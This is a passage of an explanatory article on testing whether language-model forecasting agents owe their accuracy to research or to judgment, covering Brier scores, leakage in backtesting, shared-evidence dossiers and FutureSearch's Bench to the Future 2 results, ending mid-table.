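# Testing whether a language model's forecasting accuracy comes from research or from judgment, by giving every model the same evidence

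## Research, judgment and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting agent is a language model that can call tools, usually a search engine and a page reader, over several steps before it states the probability of a future event. Researchers compare agents by giving them the same questions and scoring their probabilities against what happened. If one agent scores clearly better than another over a thousand questions, the scores alone don't show whether it found evidence the other missed or drew sounder conclusions from much the same news.

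A developer whose agent searches badly should improve its search, but finding more pages will do little for an agent that misreads good evidence. Someone who already has the relevant documents wants the model that weighs them best, which may not be the one at the top of the leaderboard.

### One question, from first search to probability

Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) work at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting. Their paper, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, includes the full record of an agent's work on a question about Nigeria. The agent had to forecast whether the Academic Staff Union of Universities would declare a nationwide strike between October 15 and December 31, 2025, and sustain it for at least seven consecutive days. A strike that began before October 15 did not count, which ruled out the two-week "warning strike" the union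 had started on October 13.

The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, restated the conditions and began searching for and reading news articles. It noted progress in the talks on five of the union's seven demands, but wrongly concluded that the strike under way already satisfied the question. A few steps later it corrected this and looked into what might follow the warning strike. It found that the union's president had threatened that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back", and that the union would meet again when the two weeks ended. It then found that many branches had voted to continue. After ten searches and seven page reads, it answered 72%. The union suspended its strike on October 22, signed an agreement with the government in December, and never called a strike that qualified.

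Engineers call this loop ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation and repeats. Liptay and colleagues allowed ten rounds of tool use, each with several searches and page reads in parallel. A typical run lasted five or six minutes and made 10 to 20 tool calls, which returned 50 to 300 search snippets and 5 to 20 full pages.

Research here covers every step that determines what evidence the agent has, including choosing searches and pages, extracting what matters from them, and deciding when to stop. Judgment is turning that evidence into a probability. The strike forecast looks mostly like a failure of judgment, because the agent had the union's reservation in its notes but left it out of its final reasoning, which relied on the threat and the union's history of escalation. Research may also have contributed to the failure. A stronger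 forecaster from the same team gave 30%, partly because the union usually grants the government some weeks of grace after suspending a warning strike, a pattern the Opus agent never considered.

A second case from the paper separates research from judgment more clearly. The agent had to forecast whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. It ran 17 searches on bill numbers and procedure, but none of them mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host and that gave the government a reason to push the bill through. The agent gave the bill a 30% chance, and the house approved it on October 29. That was a research failure, but on a second run the agent found COP30 through a broader query and still went no higher than 35%.

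The line between research and judgment is not always clear. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of web research tasks, breaks good research into forming a strategy, searching, selecting pages, reading them, updating the strategy, reconciling what the sources say, and stopping. Reconciling contradictory sources is a kind of judgment, and so was the Opus agent's correction about the start date, which led it to a new line of search. An experiment that draws the line between the finished notes and the final probability counts all of this earlier thinking as research.

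Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch (2026) apply the same distinction to questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They divide a question's difficulty into research difficulty (obtaining better information) and judgment difficulty (making better predictions from the same information). They add that research and judgment can partly substitute for each other. A forecaster who looks up how often earthquakes strike a region does not need good intuitions about earthquakes, and one who reasons well about a government's interests may predict its next move without finding a statement that announces it. Two agents can therefore reach the same score with different mixes of research and judgment, and how much judgment a question requires depends on how much the forecaster has already learned from research.

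### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. With N questions, a probability p for each, and an outcome y of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The following scores are for the two cases above and an invented third question, on which both forecasters say 10% and the event does not happen.

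| Question | Outcome | Opus 4.6 agent | Squared error | Stronger forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian strike | 0 | 0.72 | 0.518 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Brazilian bill | 1 | 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.70 | 0.090 |
| Invented question | 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | 0.339 | | 0.063 |

Liptay and colleagues picked both cases from among the Opus agent's worst forecasts. Gaps between good agents are narrower over a full question set, and the four leading agents scored between 0.131 and 0.165 on all the questions in the study.

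The score has a property that makes it hard to game. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for an inaccurate forecast, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes its expected score only by reporting its actual belief (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*). Luck still plays a large part in the score on any single question. A forecast of 20% may be excellent even if the event happens, because an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

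The Brier scores of strong agents often differ by about 0.010, and it is not obvious how large a difference that is. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds attribute this problem to the score's units, which are squared probabilities. They propose the Brier Index, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives a constant 50% forecast a score of 50 and perfect foresight a score of 100. Improving a Brier score from 0.140 to 0.130 raises the index from 62.6 to 63.9.

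Liptay and colleagues offer a different translation. They equate an improvement of 0.010 with a 50-point advantage on one question in 25, or a 10-point advantage on every question. The arithmetic is correct (0.5² / 25 and 0.1² both equal 0.01), but only if the better forecaster is exactly right and so has a penalty of zero. If the better forecaster is a distance b from the truth and the other is a further d away, their scores differ by d² + 2bd. With b at 20 points and d at 10, the difference is 0.05, five times the quoted figure. If the better forecaster is always 20 points off, a lead of 0.010 takes an advantage of only about 2.4 points per question. So if the advantage is the same on every question, a lead of 0.010 amounts to at most 10 points, and the real advantage is probably a good deal smaller.

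Even a small edge can matter. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), a persistent edge of 0.01 is often the difference between buying and selling on questions with a market price.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events, because no information about the outcome exists yet to leak. But the results take months to arrive, and the news and the mix of questions change in the meantime, so nobody can rerun last quarter's test with a new model. Pastcasting lets researchers score forecasts immediately. The agent gets a question that has already resolved, a simulated date before the resolution, and access only to information from before that date.

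Testing forecasts on resolved questions depends on keeping later information out. Any path by which it gets in is called leakage, and an ordinary search engine with a date filter leaks badly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved questions and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. One result was a missile database that went online in 2017 and whose editors added launches through 2023. Another was a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with at least one answer-revealing page, the same model's score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with badly leaking ones.

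El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped snapshots of the web instead. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, giving each of several hundred questions its own frozen corpus of tens of thousands of stored web pages. Its successor, *Bench to the Future 2*, has 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,100 pages per question.

Agents reach the stored pages through RetroSearch, a system that imitates Google. RetroSearch first runs each query through a commercial service that returns live Google results. It then looks up each page in its own store and in other archives, and drops any it cannot find. A small language model writes new snippets for the remaining pages from the opening of their stored text. The agent receives the list in Google's usual format, and if it opens a page, it gets the stored copy.

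Bosse and colleagues filled the store with a crawler that starts from background searches on a topic, derives narrower searches from them, and repeats. For their research benchmark, they did not use agents to collect the pages, because a collection built by one kind of agent might favor agents that search the same way. Any fixed store still leaves pages out, and even a well-chosen query for one of those pages returns nothing.

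RetroSearch's weak point is the live search at the start, because today's Google ranks the old pages it shows. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such a ranking can reveal later events. They searched for "jan 6" with a filter for pages from before 2020 and got results about US politics, an association that hardly existed before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to the time before the pandemic put the city's virology institute near the top. Seeing an obscure institute ranked that high gives an agent a hint, even if every word on the page is old. RetroSearch's designers acknowledge the problem, but they assumed the effect was minimal and took no steps against it. Wang and colleagues avoid it in their offline archive by ranking pages with word statistics from before the cutoff. Their method also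 returns the same results every time for the same query, which RetroSearch may not do.

No search system can remove what a model learned in training, so the questions have to come from after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. Published cutoffs are only approximate. Liptay and colleagues saw signs of later knowledge in the forecasts of Claude Opus 4.7, whose January 2026 cutoff falls after all their questions had resolved. Such knowledge is hard to check for. The common method is to see whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied the same logic to five leading models using only questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, and four of them still did better on the older questions. These models had not memorized the answers but knew more about the months close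 to their training. A model with a more recent cutoff would have this advantage even if all the models read the same documents, and its higher accuracy would be mistaken for better judgment.

### Holding the evidence fixed

A frozen corpus gives every agent the same web to search, but each agent still decides what to read. The shared-evidence test removes that choice. In the own-research condition, each model searches for itself and then forecasts, so its Brier score reflects both research and judgment. In the shared-evidence condition, the experimenters prepare one dossier of written research for each question, give it to every model and remove the search tools. The gathering model is the one whose searches and notes produced the dossier, and the judging models are those that use it to estimate probabilities. Because the judging models all have the same evidence, none can score better by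 having searched better. If a model leads when it searches for itself and keeps about the same lead on the shared dossiers, its advantage more likely comes from judgment than from research. If the lead shrinks or passes to another model, some of it probably came from research, or from a good fit between how that model searches and how it reads what it finds.

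## Preparing the shared evidence

Before a shared-evidence test, a model has to search for the evidence and write it up. The experimenters choose that model and the date of its search. They also decide whether the models being tested get whole pages or a digest, and whether other people's forecasts count as evidence. Each choice fixes part of the work for every model tested, so the models can't differ on that part.

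### Research in October, forecasts later

Bosse and colleagues split forecasting into two stages to test 1,499 automatically generated questions due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025. In the first stage, an agent researched each question on the live web, using Google searches and a tool that answers questions about a given page. The agent did most of this research on October 21–23 and retried failed queries on October 27. In the second stage, a model received the question and the finished research in one prompt and made its forecast in a single call, without tools. The prompt gave the date of the research as the current date, even if the call came weeks later.

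The researchers told the first-stage agent that it would have no internet access when it made its forecast, so its notes had to contain everything useful. They suggested including background, recent figures, base rates, existing forecasts, and arguments for yes and for no. They also encouraged the agent to add its own reasoning and level of uncertainty, and to organize the notes for its "future self". In the second stage, before answering, the model had to work through a list that included the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changed, a reason for each answer, and the odds at which it would bet on either side.

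This split let Bosse and colleagues test Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released near the end of 2025, after the research was done. If the model had searched the live web then, it would have found weeks of extra news and the answers to some of the questions, so they gave it GPT-5's notes from October instead.

| Gathering model | Judging model | Reasoning setting of judging model | Brier score | 95% interval |
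|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | low | 0.134 | 0.123–0.146 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | low | 0.149 | 0.141–0.157 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 Mini | medium | 0.155 | 0.146–0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | on | 0.165 | 0.155–0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 0.179 | 0.168–0.191 |

Models can be compared on judgment only if they read the same notes. On GPT-5's notes, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.015, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by 0.006. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Flash by 0.014. When the team redrew the question set at random 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first in every sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro always beat Flash, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of samples.

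GPT-5 also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.016, but each model forecast from its own research. Bosse and colleagues ran neither model on the other's notes, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-5 found better evidence or drew better conclusions.

Even with the same notes, the comparisons are not fully controlled because the models used different reasoning settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with extended reasoning on and Flash with it off, which may partly explain why Flash did worse. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini despite a lower reasoning setting, which makes its small lead a little more convincing.

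The research began six days after the question window opened, so some of the events may already have happened by then. The notes on those questions could contain the answer, and a model would only have to find it. This would make the questions easier for every judging model, though it would not obviously favor one over another.

### One searcher for every model

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses shared evidence throughout. The benchmark takes 20 events a day from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated outcome occurs. One event can contain many yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship. The October 2025 results cover 1,367 events with 72,136 markets, and 76% of the events are about sports.

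OpenAI's GPT-4o searches the web for each event, with instructions to find exactly ten recent, relevant sources and return a web address, an English title and a three-sentence summary for each. Every judging model then receives the same summaries and the latest Kalshi prices. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts made less than three hours before an event resolved, because by then access to the latest news matters more than reasoning.

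The test covered 23 models and model settings. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the lowest (best) Brier score, 0.184, followed by Grok 4 at 0.189, Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.194 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.197. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker open model, scored 0.219. The margins of error were between 0.005 and 0.008, so some of the gaps near the top are too small to mean much.

Models can judge the same evidence differently, as their forecasts for one soccer match show. Real Madrid was due to play the Saudi club Al Hilal on June 18, 2025, and the market gave Madrid a 74% chance of winning. The ten summaries favored Madrid but reported that its forward Kylian Mbappé was ill, its defense had injuries, and the team was adapting to a new coach. Al Hilal was missing its top scorer. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance and raised the chance of a draw to 20%, citing Madrid's problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning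 covered the same problems but gave more weight to Al Hilal's missing scorer, and its forecast for Madrid was 79%.

Yang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the models' written explanations from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tied at 3.66 for extracting evidence from the sources, but GPT-5 scored 4.14 for combining it and Gemini only 3.19. Human raters graded 170 explanations and differed from Claude by less than half a point on average. Yang and colleagues concluded that once models handle sources competently, higher-order reasoning makes the difference and better source handling adds little. Their format may have contributed to this result, because a model given ten three-sentence summaries has very little evidence left to extract.

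### When the dossier contains a price

Unlike a news report, a market price is itself a forecast, because traders have read the news, weighed it and bet on their conclusions. A model can therefore score well by repeating the price, without using its own judgment.

Yang and colleagues tested four versions of the context on a subset of 100 events. The models did best with both news and prices and worst with neither. With prices alone, they did only slightly worse on average than with both, although the quality of their forecasts varied more. With news alone, they did better than with neither but worse than with both. News helped more in politics than in sports and entertainment. Since sports make up most of the benchmark, much of the models' accuracy in its main results probably comes from the prices.

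A shared price also pulls the models' forecasts together. Suppose a model gives weight w to the market price m and the rest to its own estimate p:

forecast = w × m + (1 − w) × p

If two models give the market price the same weight w, the gap between their forecasts is (1 − w) times the gap between their own estimates. With a price of 50% and a weight of 0.8, estimates of 60% and 30% become forecasts of 52% and 46%, so a 30-point disagreement shrinks to 6 points. If the models use different weights, one may score better simply because it gave the market price more weight. Knowing when to rely on a market is a useful skill, but it is different from weighing evidence.

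In Prophet Arena, a forecaster that only repeated the market price would have scored 0.187 and finished third, behind two settings of GPT-5. The other 21 entries were all given the price but scored worse than that forecaster would have, although several of the differences were within the margin of error.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers a cleaner measurement. It tested the same models with and without "freeze values." For a question taken from a prediction market or forecasting site, the freeze value is the crowd's forecast on the day the researchers drew up the question set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.122 with freeze values and 0.136 without them (lower is better). The whole gain came from the market questions, where its score improved from 0.133 to 0.107. On questions built from datasets,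 where the freeze value is a background figure such as a chess player's current rating, it scored 0.138 either way.

Some models almost always closely follow the market forecast when their prompt includes one. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, quotes the benchmark's managers on GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt. It submitted the market's exact number on 26 of 122 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ForecastBench now has a "Baseline" category, in which models receive no market forecasts, and a "Tournament" category, in which they receive the current one.

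Evidence that leaves out the price can still include other people's forecasts, because journalists and analysts publish them too. Four of the ten summaries for the Real Madrid match reported betting odds or experts' predictions. Bosse and colleagues told their research agent to look for existing forecasts, so their notes may contain some too. They reduced the problem earlier by telling the question-writing agents to avoid questions on which a forecaster could hardly do better than by looking up an existing forecast.

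### Full pages, summaries and research reports

The form of the evidence determines how much of the reading and weighing is left for the judging model.

| Form | What the gathering model or search system has done | What the judging model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full pages | Chosen the pages | Find the relevant passages, reconcile the sources, weigh them |
| Search snippets | Chosen the pages and a short extract from each | Guess at the missing context, reconcile, weigh |
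| A summary of each source | Chosen the sources and the facts worth keeping | Reconcile the sources and weigh them |
| A research report | Chosen, reconciled and arranged the evidence, often with arguments for each side | Check the reasoning and settle on a probability |

Full pages leave the most work to the judging model, but providing many of them may help little. In the leakage study by El Lahib and colleagues, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b received an average of 73.5 pages per question that contained nothing from after the cutoff. It scored 0.242, against 0.244 with no pages. The pages may have contained little useful information, or the model may have failed to find what mattered among so many. If the second explanation is right, a good summary would have helped, and the model would have looked like a better judge.

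A common compromise is to give models summaries of news articles. In *ForecastBench*, a language model wrote queries for a news service, filtered the articles for relevance and summarized them for the forecasting prompt. The summaries did not improve the scores of 2024 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 0.122 with freeze values alone and 0.127 when news was added.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models the same 30 article summaries for each of 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The summaries came from AskNews, a commercial service that finds articles and has a language model condense each into a few sentences. OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 0.135. GPT-4o mini had the worst, 0.274, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

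Metaculus tournaments also include bots that pair a model with a news service. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions one called "metac-gemini-2-5-pro+asknews", which finished 37th of 551 in the site's Summer 2025 Cup. Comparing bots that differ only in the model would come close to a shared-evidence test, as long as the service returned the same articles to each.

The most heavily processed form of evidence is a finished research report. The dataset that FutureSearch released with *Bench to the Future 2* contains one for nearly every question. FutureSearch's strongest forecasting agent wrote the reports from stored pages. They average about 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. FutureSearch used this research for its shared-evidence experiment in April 2026. The dataset keeps the agent's probability and final rationale in separate columns from the research, so an experimenter can give models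 the research without the agent's forecast.

A report still reflects its author's judgment after the probability is removed. The author decides which facts to include and which arguments to group together, and those decisions depend on what the author thinks is likely to happen. If the Opus agent had written a dossier on the Nigerian strike based on its final reasoning, which left out the union's reservation, every judging model would have read a one-sided case for a strike. They would probably all have been overconfident, and a choice the gathering model made would have lowered their scores for judgment.

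Mistakes in the search also affect every model that reads the evidence. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues describe a test on 100 Kalshi events that had closed before October 2023. The outcomes were public and fell within the period covered by every model's training data, so a competent search should have found the answers. Adding sources improved the models' answers on some events but often made them less accurate on the events the models recalled worst. Yang and colleagues suspect that sources full of similar dates and figures misled the models, especially on questions about a financial indicator or an approval rating on a particular day.

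Their case study of two nearly identical questions about the price of Bitcoin, five days apart in July 2025, supports the same conclusion. Sources helped the forecasts on one date and hurt them on the other, although the paper is inconsistent about which. The list for July 4 was certainly poor. One summary put the price at $107,024 on July 2, while another described Bitcoin as struggling to get past $70,000. All the models received the same confusing list, so the comparison was still fair. But seeing through bad sources is only one part of judgment, and a model that does it well may not be the best at weighing good ones.

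### Instructions and authorship

The instructions given with the evidence can change how models rank, even when the evidence stays the same. Lu kept the articles fixed but tried a second prompt, which asked each model to write a scene in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the question after its outcome is known. With this prompt, o3's score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and it fell from first place to fifth. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 0.188 to 0.194, which put it above o3.

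Few experimenters would ask for a forecast in this way, and ordinary changes of wording seem to matter much less. Yang and colleagues compared their normal prompt with a shorter version, a longer one and one rewritten by another model. Across five models, the scores moved by no more than about 0.010, and GPT-5 ranked first with every prompt. A shift of 0.010 is still as large as many of the gaps between leading models, so a close result could depend on the prompt.

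Prophet Arena's prompt also includes a ranking of the sources and an instruction to give more weight to those near the top, so part of the weighing is done before the judging model begins. Yang and colleagues do not report what happens if the order changes, and neither they nor Bosse and colleagues report tests of longer or shorter versions of the same evidence.

Neither team directly tested whether a model does better with notes it wrote itself. One way to test this would be to have a second model rewrite the notes without changing the facts. The published scores allow a rough check. In both of Bosse and colleagues' comparisons within a model family, the higher-scoring model had also written the notes, so GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Flash could partly come from using their own notes.

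Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 on GPT-5's own notes, so familiarity with the notes was not decisive. Gemini 3 Pro may even have benefited from not having written them, since a different model may catch errors that the author would repeat. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 Mini reduces both effects, because neither model wrote the notes. Gemini 3 Pro won that comparison by 0.021, although GPT-5 Mini may still find the style of a larger model from its own family easier to follow. In Prophet Arena, GPT-4o wrote all the summaries and came 16th, with a score of 0.198, so any advantage from reading its own work was too small to lift it above the middle of the table.

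### Evidence from after the cutoff

A dossier prepared after the event can reveal the outcome. El Lahib and colleagues' audit of date filters also covered DuckDuckGo, where the figures were worse than on Google. DuckDuckGo's filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 81% of questions, and at least one page that revealed the answer for 55%. On both search engines, about a third of all the pages contained something from after the cutoff. On Google, this share fell from 46% for questions with cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 to 27% for those from 2025, probably because editors had had less time to update the newer pages.

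Checking the date printed on a page is not enough to exclude information from after a question's cutoff. For a question with a cutoff in November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO, the search returned a page that listed 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland's entry in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer without stating it. One question, with a cutoff in October 2021, asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no war, which was enough to work out the answer. If a model gathering evidence had summarized that page without the dates, a reader of the dossier could not have spotted the leak.

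When every model reads the same page that leaks the answer, they all have the same information, but the test then measures whether a model finds the answer and relies on it, not how well it forecasts. gpt-oss-120b sometimes failed to do this. When it received only pages that revealed the answer, its median squared error was 0.014, but its mean was 0.129, because it came close to the right answer on most questions and was badly wrong on a few. A difference between two models on such questions could look like a difference in their judgment about the future.

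Lu suggests that news summarized by a language model may be more resistant to leakage. Lu collected the news for the main 334 questions after the fact, with a limit on the publication date, and the news for another 130 on the day each question opened. The models' scores on the two sets did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because the two sets contain different questions from different months, and a difference in difficulty could have hidden the effect of a leak.

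It is safer to gather the evidence while the outcome is still unknown, as Yang and colleagues do every day and Bosse and colleagues did in October 2025. Researchers can then store the notes for models that come out later, although those models' training data may include the outcomes.

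## The Bench to the Future 2 experiment

In April 2026, Liptay and colleagues ranked four models as forecasting agents that did their own research. They then removed the search tools, gave all four models the same stored research and ranked them again on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.012 when the models did their own research, but trailed it by 0.012 when they shared the same evidence. Prophet Arena had already given models identical news and prices, but its models never search for themselves, so it has no own-research ranking to compare against.

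### Questions, pages and models

The questions came from the 1,499 that Bosse and colleagues generated between September 27 and October 2, 2025. Their agents started from news articles and revenue forecasts for S&P 500 companies, researched each topic on the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then rated the drafts, and the team dropped those that looked ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. One of the remaining questions asked whether a NATO member would shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory, and another asked whether Coco Gauff would win the women's tennis Player of the Year award.

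Liptay and colleagues removed 82 more questions. Some had ambiguous criteria or a doubtful outcome, some had answers a forecaster could have known in advance, and others had inconsistent dates for writing, page collection and resolution. The removed questions seem to have been easy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the full set and 0.138 on the 1,417 questions that remain, so it must have scored roughly 0.06 on the 82 removed. According to FutureSearch, 27.3% of the remaining questions resolved yes. A forecaster who gave that probability every time would score about 0.20.

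In January 2026, AI agents also determined the outcomes. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent looked up each answer, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 handled cases where they disagreed. A human forecaster who checked 100 of the original questions for Bosse and colleagues found four errors. Some errors probably survived the later filtering, but both rankings use the same outcomes, so a few wrong outcomes can't easily explain why the rankings have different leaders.

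In the own-research condition, the agents searched a frozen corpus of about 16.2 million documents, with between 6,000 and 19,000 for each question. Roughly 8.7 million of the documents were distinct, because many served more than one question.

To check that the questions were hard but not hopeless, Liptay and colleagues picked 200 that had given earlier Gemini 3 Pro forecasts trouble and ran the Opus agent eight times on each. The agent was on the wrong side of 50% in all eight runs on 89 questions, on the right side every time on 36, and mixed on the other 75. Liptay and colleagues could not tell whether the agent failed on the 89 because the store lacked the key fact, the question was too hard for it, or an unlikely event happened.

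The four models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta. The first three ran at their "high" reasoning or effort settings, and all four had training cutoffs before October 2025.

### The two rankings

In the own-research condition, each model had a search tool and a page reader, both limited to stored pages. Its instructions were to research the question, "produce the most accurate probabilistic forecast you can" and give a brief rationale. The prompt contained no advice on how to forecast, because Liptay and colleagues wanted to approximate what a paying subscriber gets by typing a question into a chatbot. A forecast cost an average of 55 cents with Opus, 30 with Gemini, 24 with GPT-5.4 and 14 with Grok.

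In the shared-evidence condition, the models had no tools. Each received the question's dossier and a two-sentence prompt to give the probability of a yes "based on the information provided" and, again, a brief rationale.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, shared evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 | 0.022 worse |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.002 better |
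| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.005 worse |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 (1,300 questions) | 0.163 | 0.002 better |

Technical failures left the Grok agent without forecasts on 117 questions, so its own-research score covers only 1,300. This probably makes little difference. Grok trailed Opus by 0.033 on the questions both answered, which implies that Opus scored about 0.132 on them, almost the same as on the full set.

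When the models did their own research, the 95% interval for Opus's lead over Gemini was 0.002 to 0.021, so the lead is statistically significant but could be very small. The intervals for Opus's leads over GPT-5.4 (0.012 to 0.029) and Grok (0.022 to 0.044) are further from zero.

With the shared dossiers, Opus and Gemini swapped first and second place, and the other two models stayed third and fourth. The gap between best and worst fell from 0.034 to 0.022. Some narrowing would be expected if the agents differed in how well they searched.

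### What Liptay and colleagues concluded

Liptay and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus led because it searched better or judged better. Its score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153 with the dossiers, which they took as a sign that the Opus agent finds information the dossiers lack. The other three models were slightly or clearly better at separating events that happened from events that didn't when they used the dossiers, so Liptay and colleagues concluded that the dossiers were probably better than what those three agents had found for themselves.

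FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* makes a broader claim. It describes Opus as "dramatically better" than Gemini at working out what to search for and recognizing when it has found it, but says Gemini weighs the same information more accurately. The writer thinks it reasonable to generalize from forecasting to other work, and recalls watching Opus work hard on queries that Gemini answered quickly from little evidence. In one place the article is more cautious, saying only that Gemini "might be better" for someone who already has all the evidence.

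Another benchmark gives the claim about research some support. Deep Research Bench tests web research without asking for forecasts, and people checked the answers to its tasks. On FutureSearch's leaderboard for it, Opus 4.6 scored 0.553 at its high setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.478 (higher is better). Their estimated running times were almost equal, at 183 and 187 seconds, so Gemini's lower score on these tasks was not due to stopping early. This evidence is not fully independent, because FutureSearch runs both benchmarks and used Deep Research Bench to tune its agent software.

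The claim about judgment rests on much less. It comes from a single comparison, with one set of dossiers and one short prompt.

### Where the claims go beyond the tables

FutureSearch calls the differences between Opus and Gemini in both conditions "large and statistically significant", but the paper gives an interval for the difference between the two models only in the own-research condition. For the shared dossiers, Liptay and colleagues compared each model with a fifth forecast, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had made from the same dossiers with a longer prompt. That forecast scored 0.129. Gemini with the short prompt did worse than it by an interval of 0.006 to 0.018, and Opus did worse by an interval of 0.015 to 0.033.

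Gemini's lead may well be significant, but readers can't tell from the published figures. To find out, they would need to take the difference between the two models' squared errors on each question, then resample the questions many times to see how much the average difference varies. FutureSearch recommends this method for its later benchmark because a confidence interval on one model's score mostly reflects how hard the questions are.

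Liptay and colleagues also write that agents did "significantly worse" with the dossiers than with their own research. That fits Opus, but GPT-5.4's score worsened by only 0.005, and Gemini and Grok both scored slightly better with the dossiers, although Grok's two scores cover different numbers of questions. Averaged over the four models, forecasts were about 0.006 worse with the dossiers, almost entirely because of Opus. The paper has no intervals for these changes, so the small ones may be noise. Liptay and colleagues similarly overstate the change in calibration, saying it declined for all the models when Gemini's figure was 0.012 in both conditions.

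Liptay and colleagues also argue in favor of their frozen corpus that agents searching its stored pages were more accurate than agents with access to the live web. This is true if the Opus agent, which scored 0.131, is compared with Gemini 3 Pro's original forecast from live-web notes, which scored 0.138, but Opus is the newer model. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the same live-web notes with the longer prompt and scored 0.129, slightly better than any of the four agents searching stored pages.

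### The effect of a longer prompt

The longer prompt came from the earlier study by Bosse and colleagues. Besides the checklist that a model had to work through before answering, it contained about a page of advice. This included putting extra weight on the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time", and growing skeptical of a promised event if most of the time for it had passed without news. The advice also covered thinking about the incentives of powerful people, imagining how the forecast might turn out wrong, and not favoring round numbers.

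With the same dossiers, this longer prompt improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.129. The improvement of 0.012 is as large as Gemini's lead over Opus. Because Gemini also made the fifth forecast, the interval printed beside its score, 0.006 to 0.018, is in effect the interval for this improvement.

The advice about the status quo may explain part of the gain. Most of the questions asked whether something would happen within eleven weeks, and nearly three-quarters resolved no. Even with the longer prompt, the models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average probabilities of 37% to 42% on a set where 29% resolved yes. Models that overestimate the chance of yes should do better when a prompt pushes them toward no. Neither team tested the parts of the prompt separately, so other advice may have mattered more.

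The reasoning setting may also have changed along with the prompt. Bosse and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning. Liptay and colleagues say they repeated "this exact setup" with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they don't give the reasoning setting. If they kept the low setting, the forecast that scored 0.129 was made with less reasoning than the one that scored 0.141.

Three other comparisons in the paper help to put the prompt effect in proportion.

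| What changed | What stayed the same | Brier score | 95% interval for the change |
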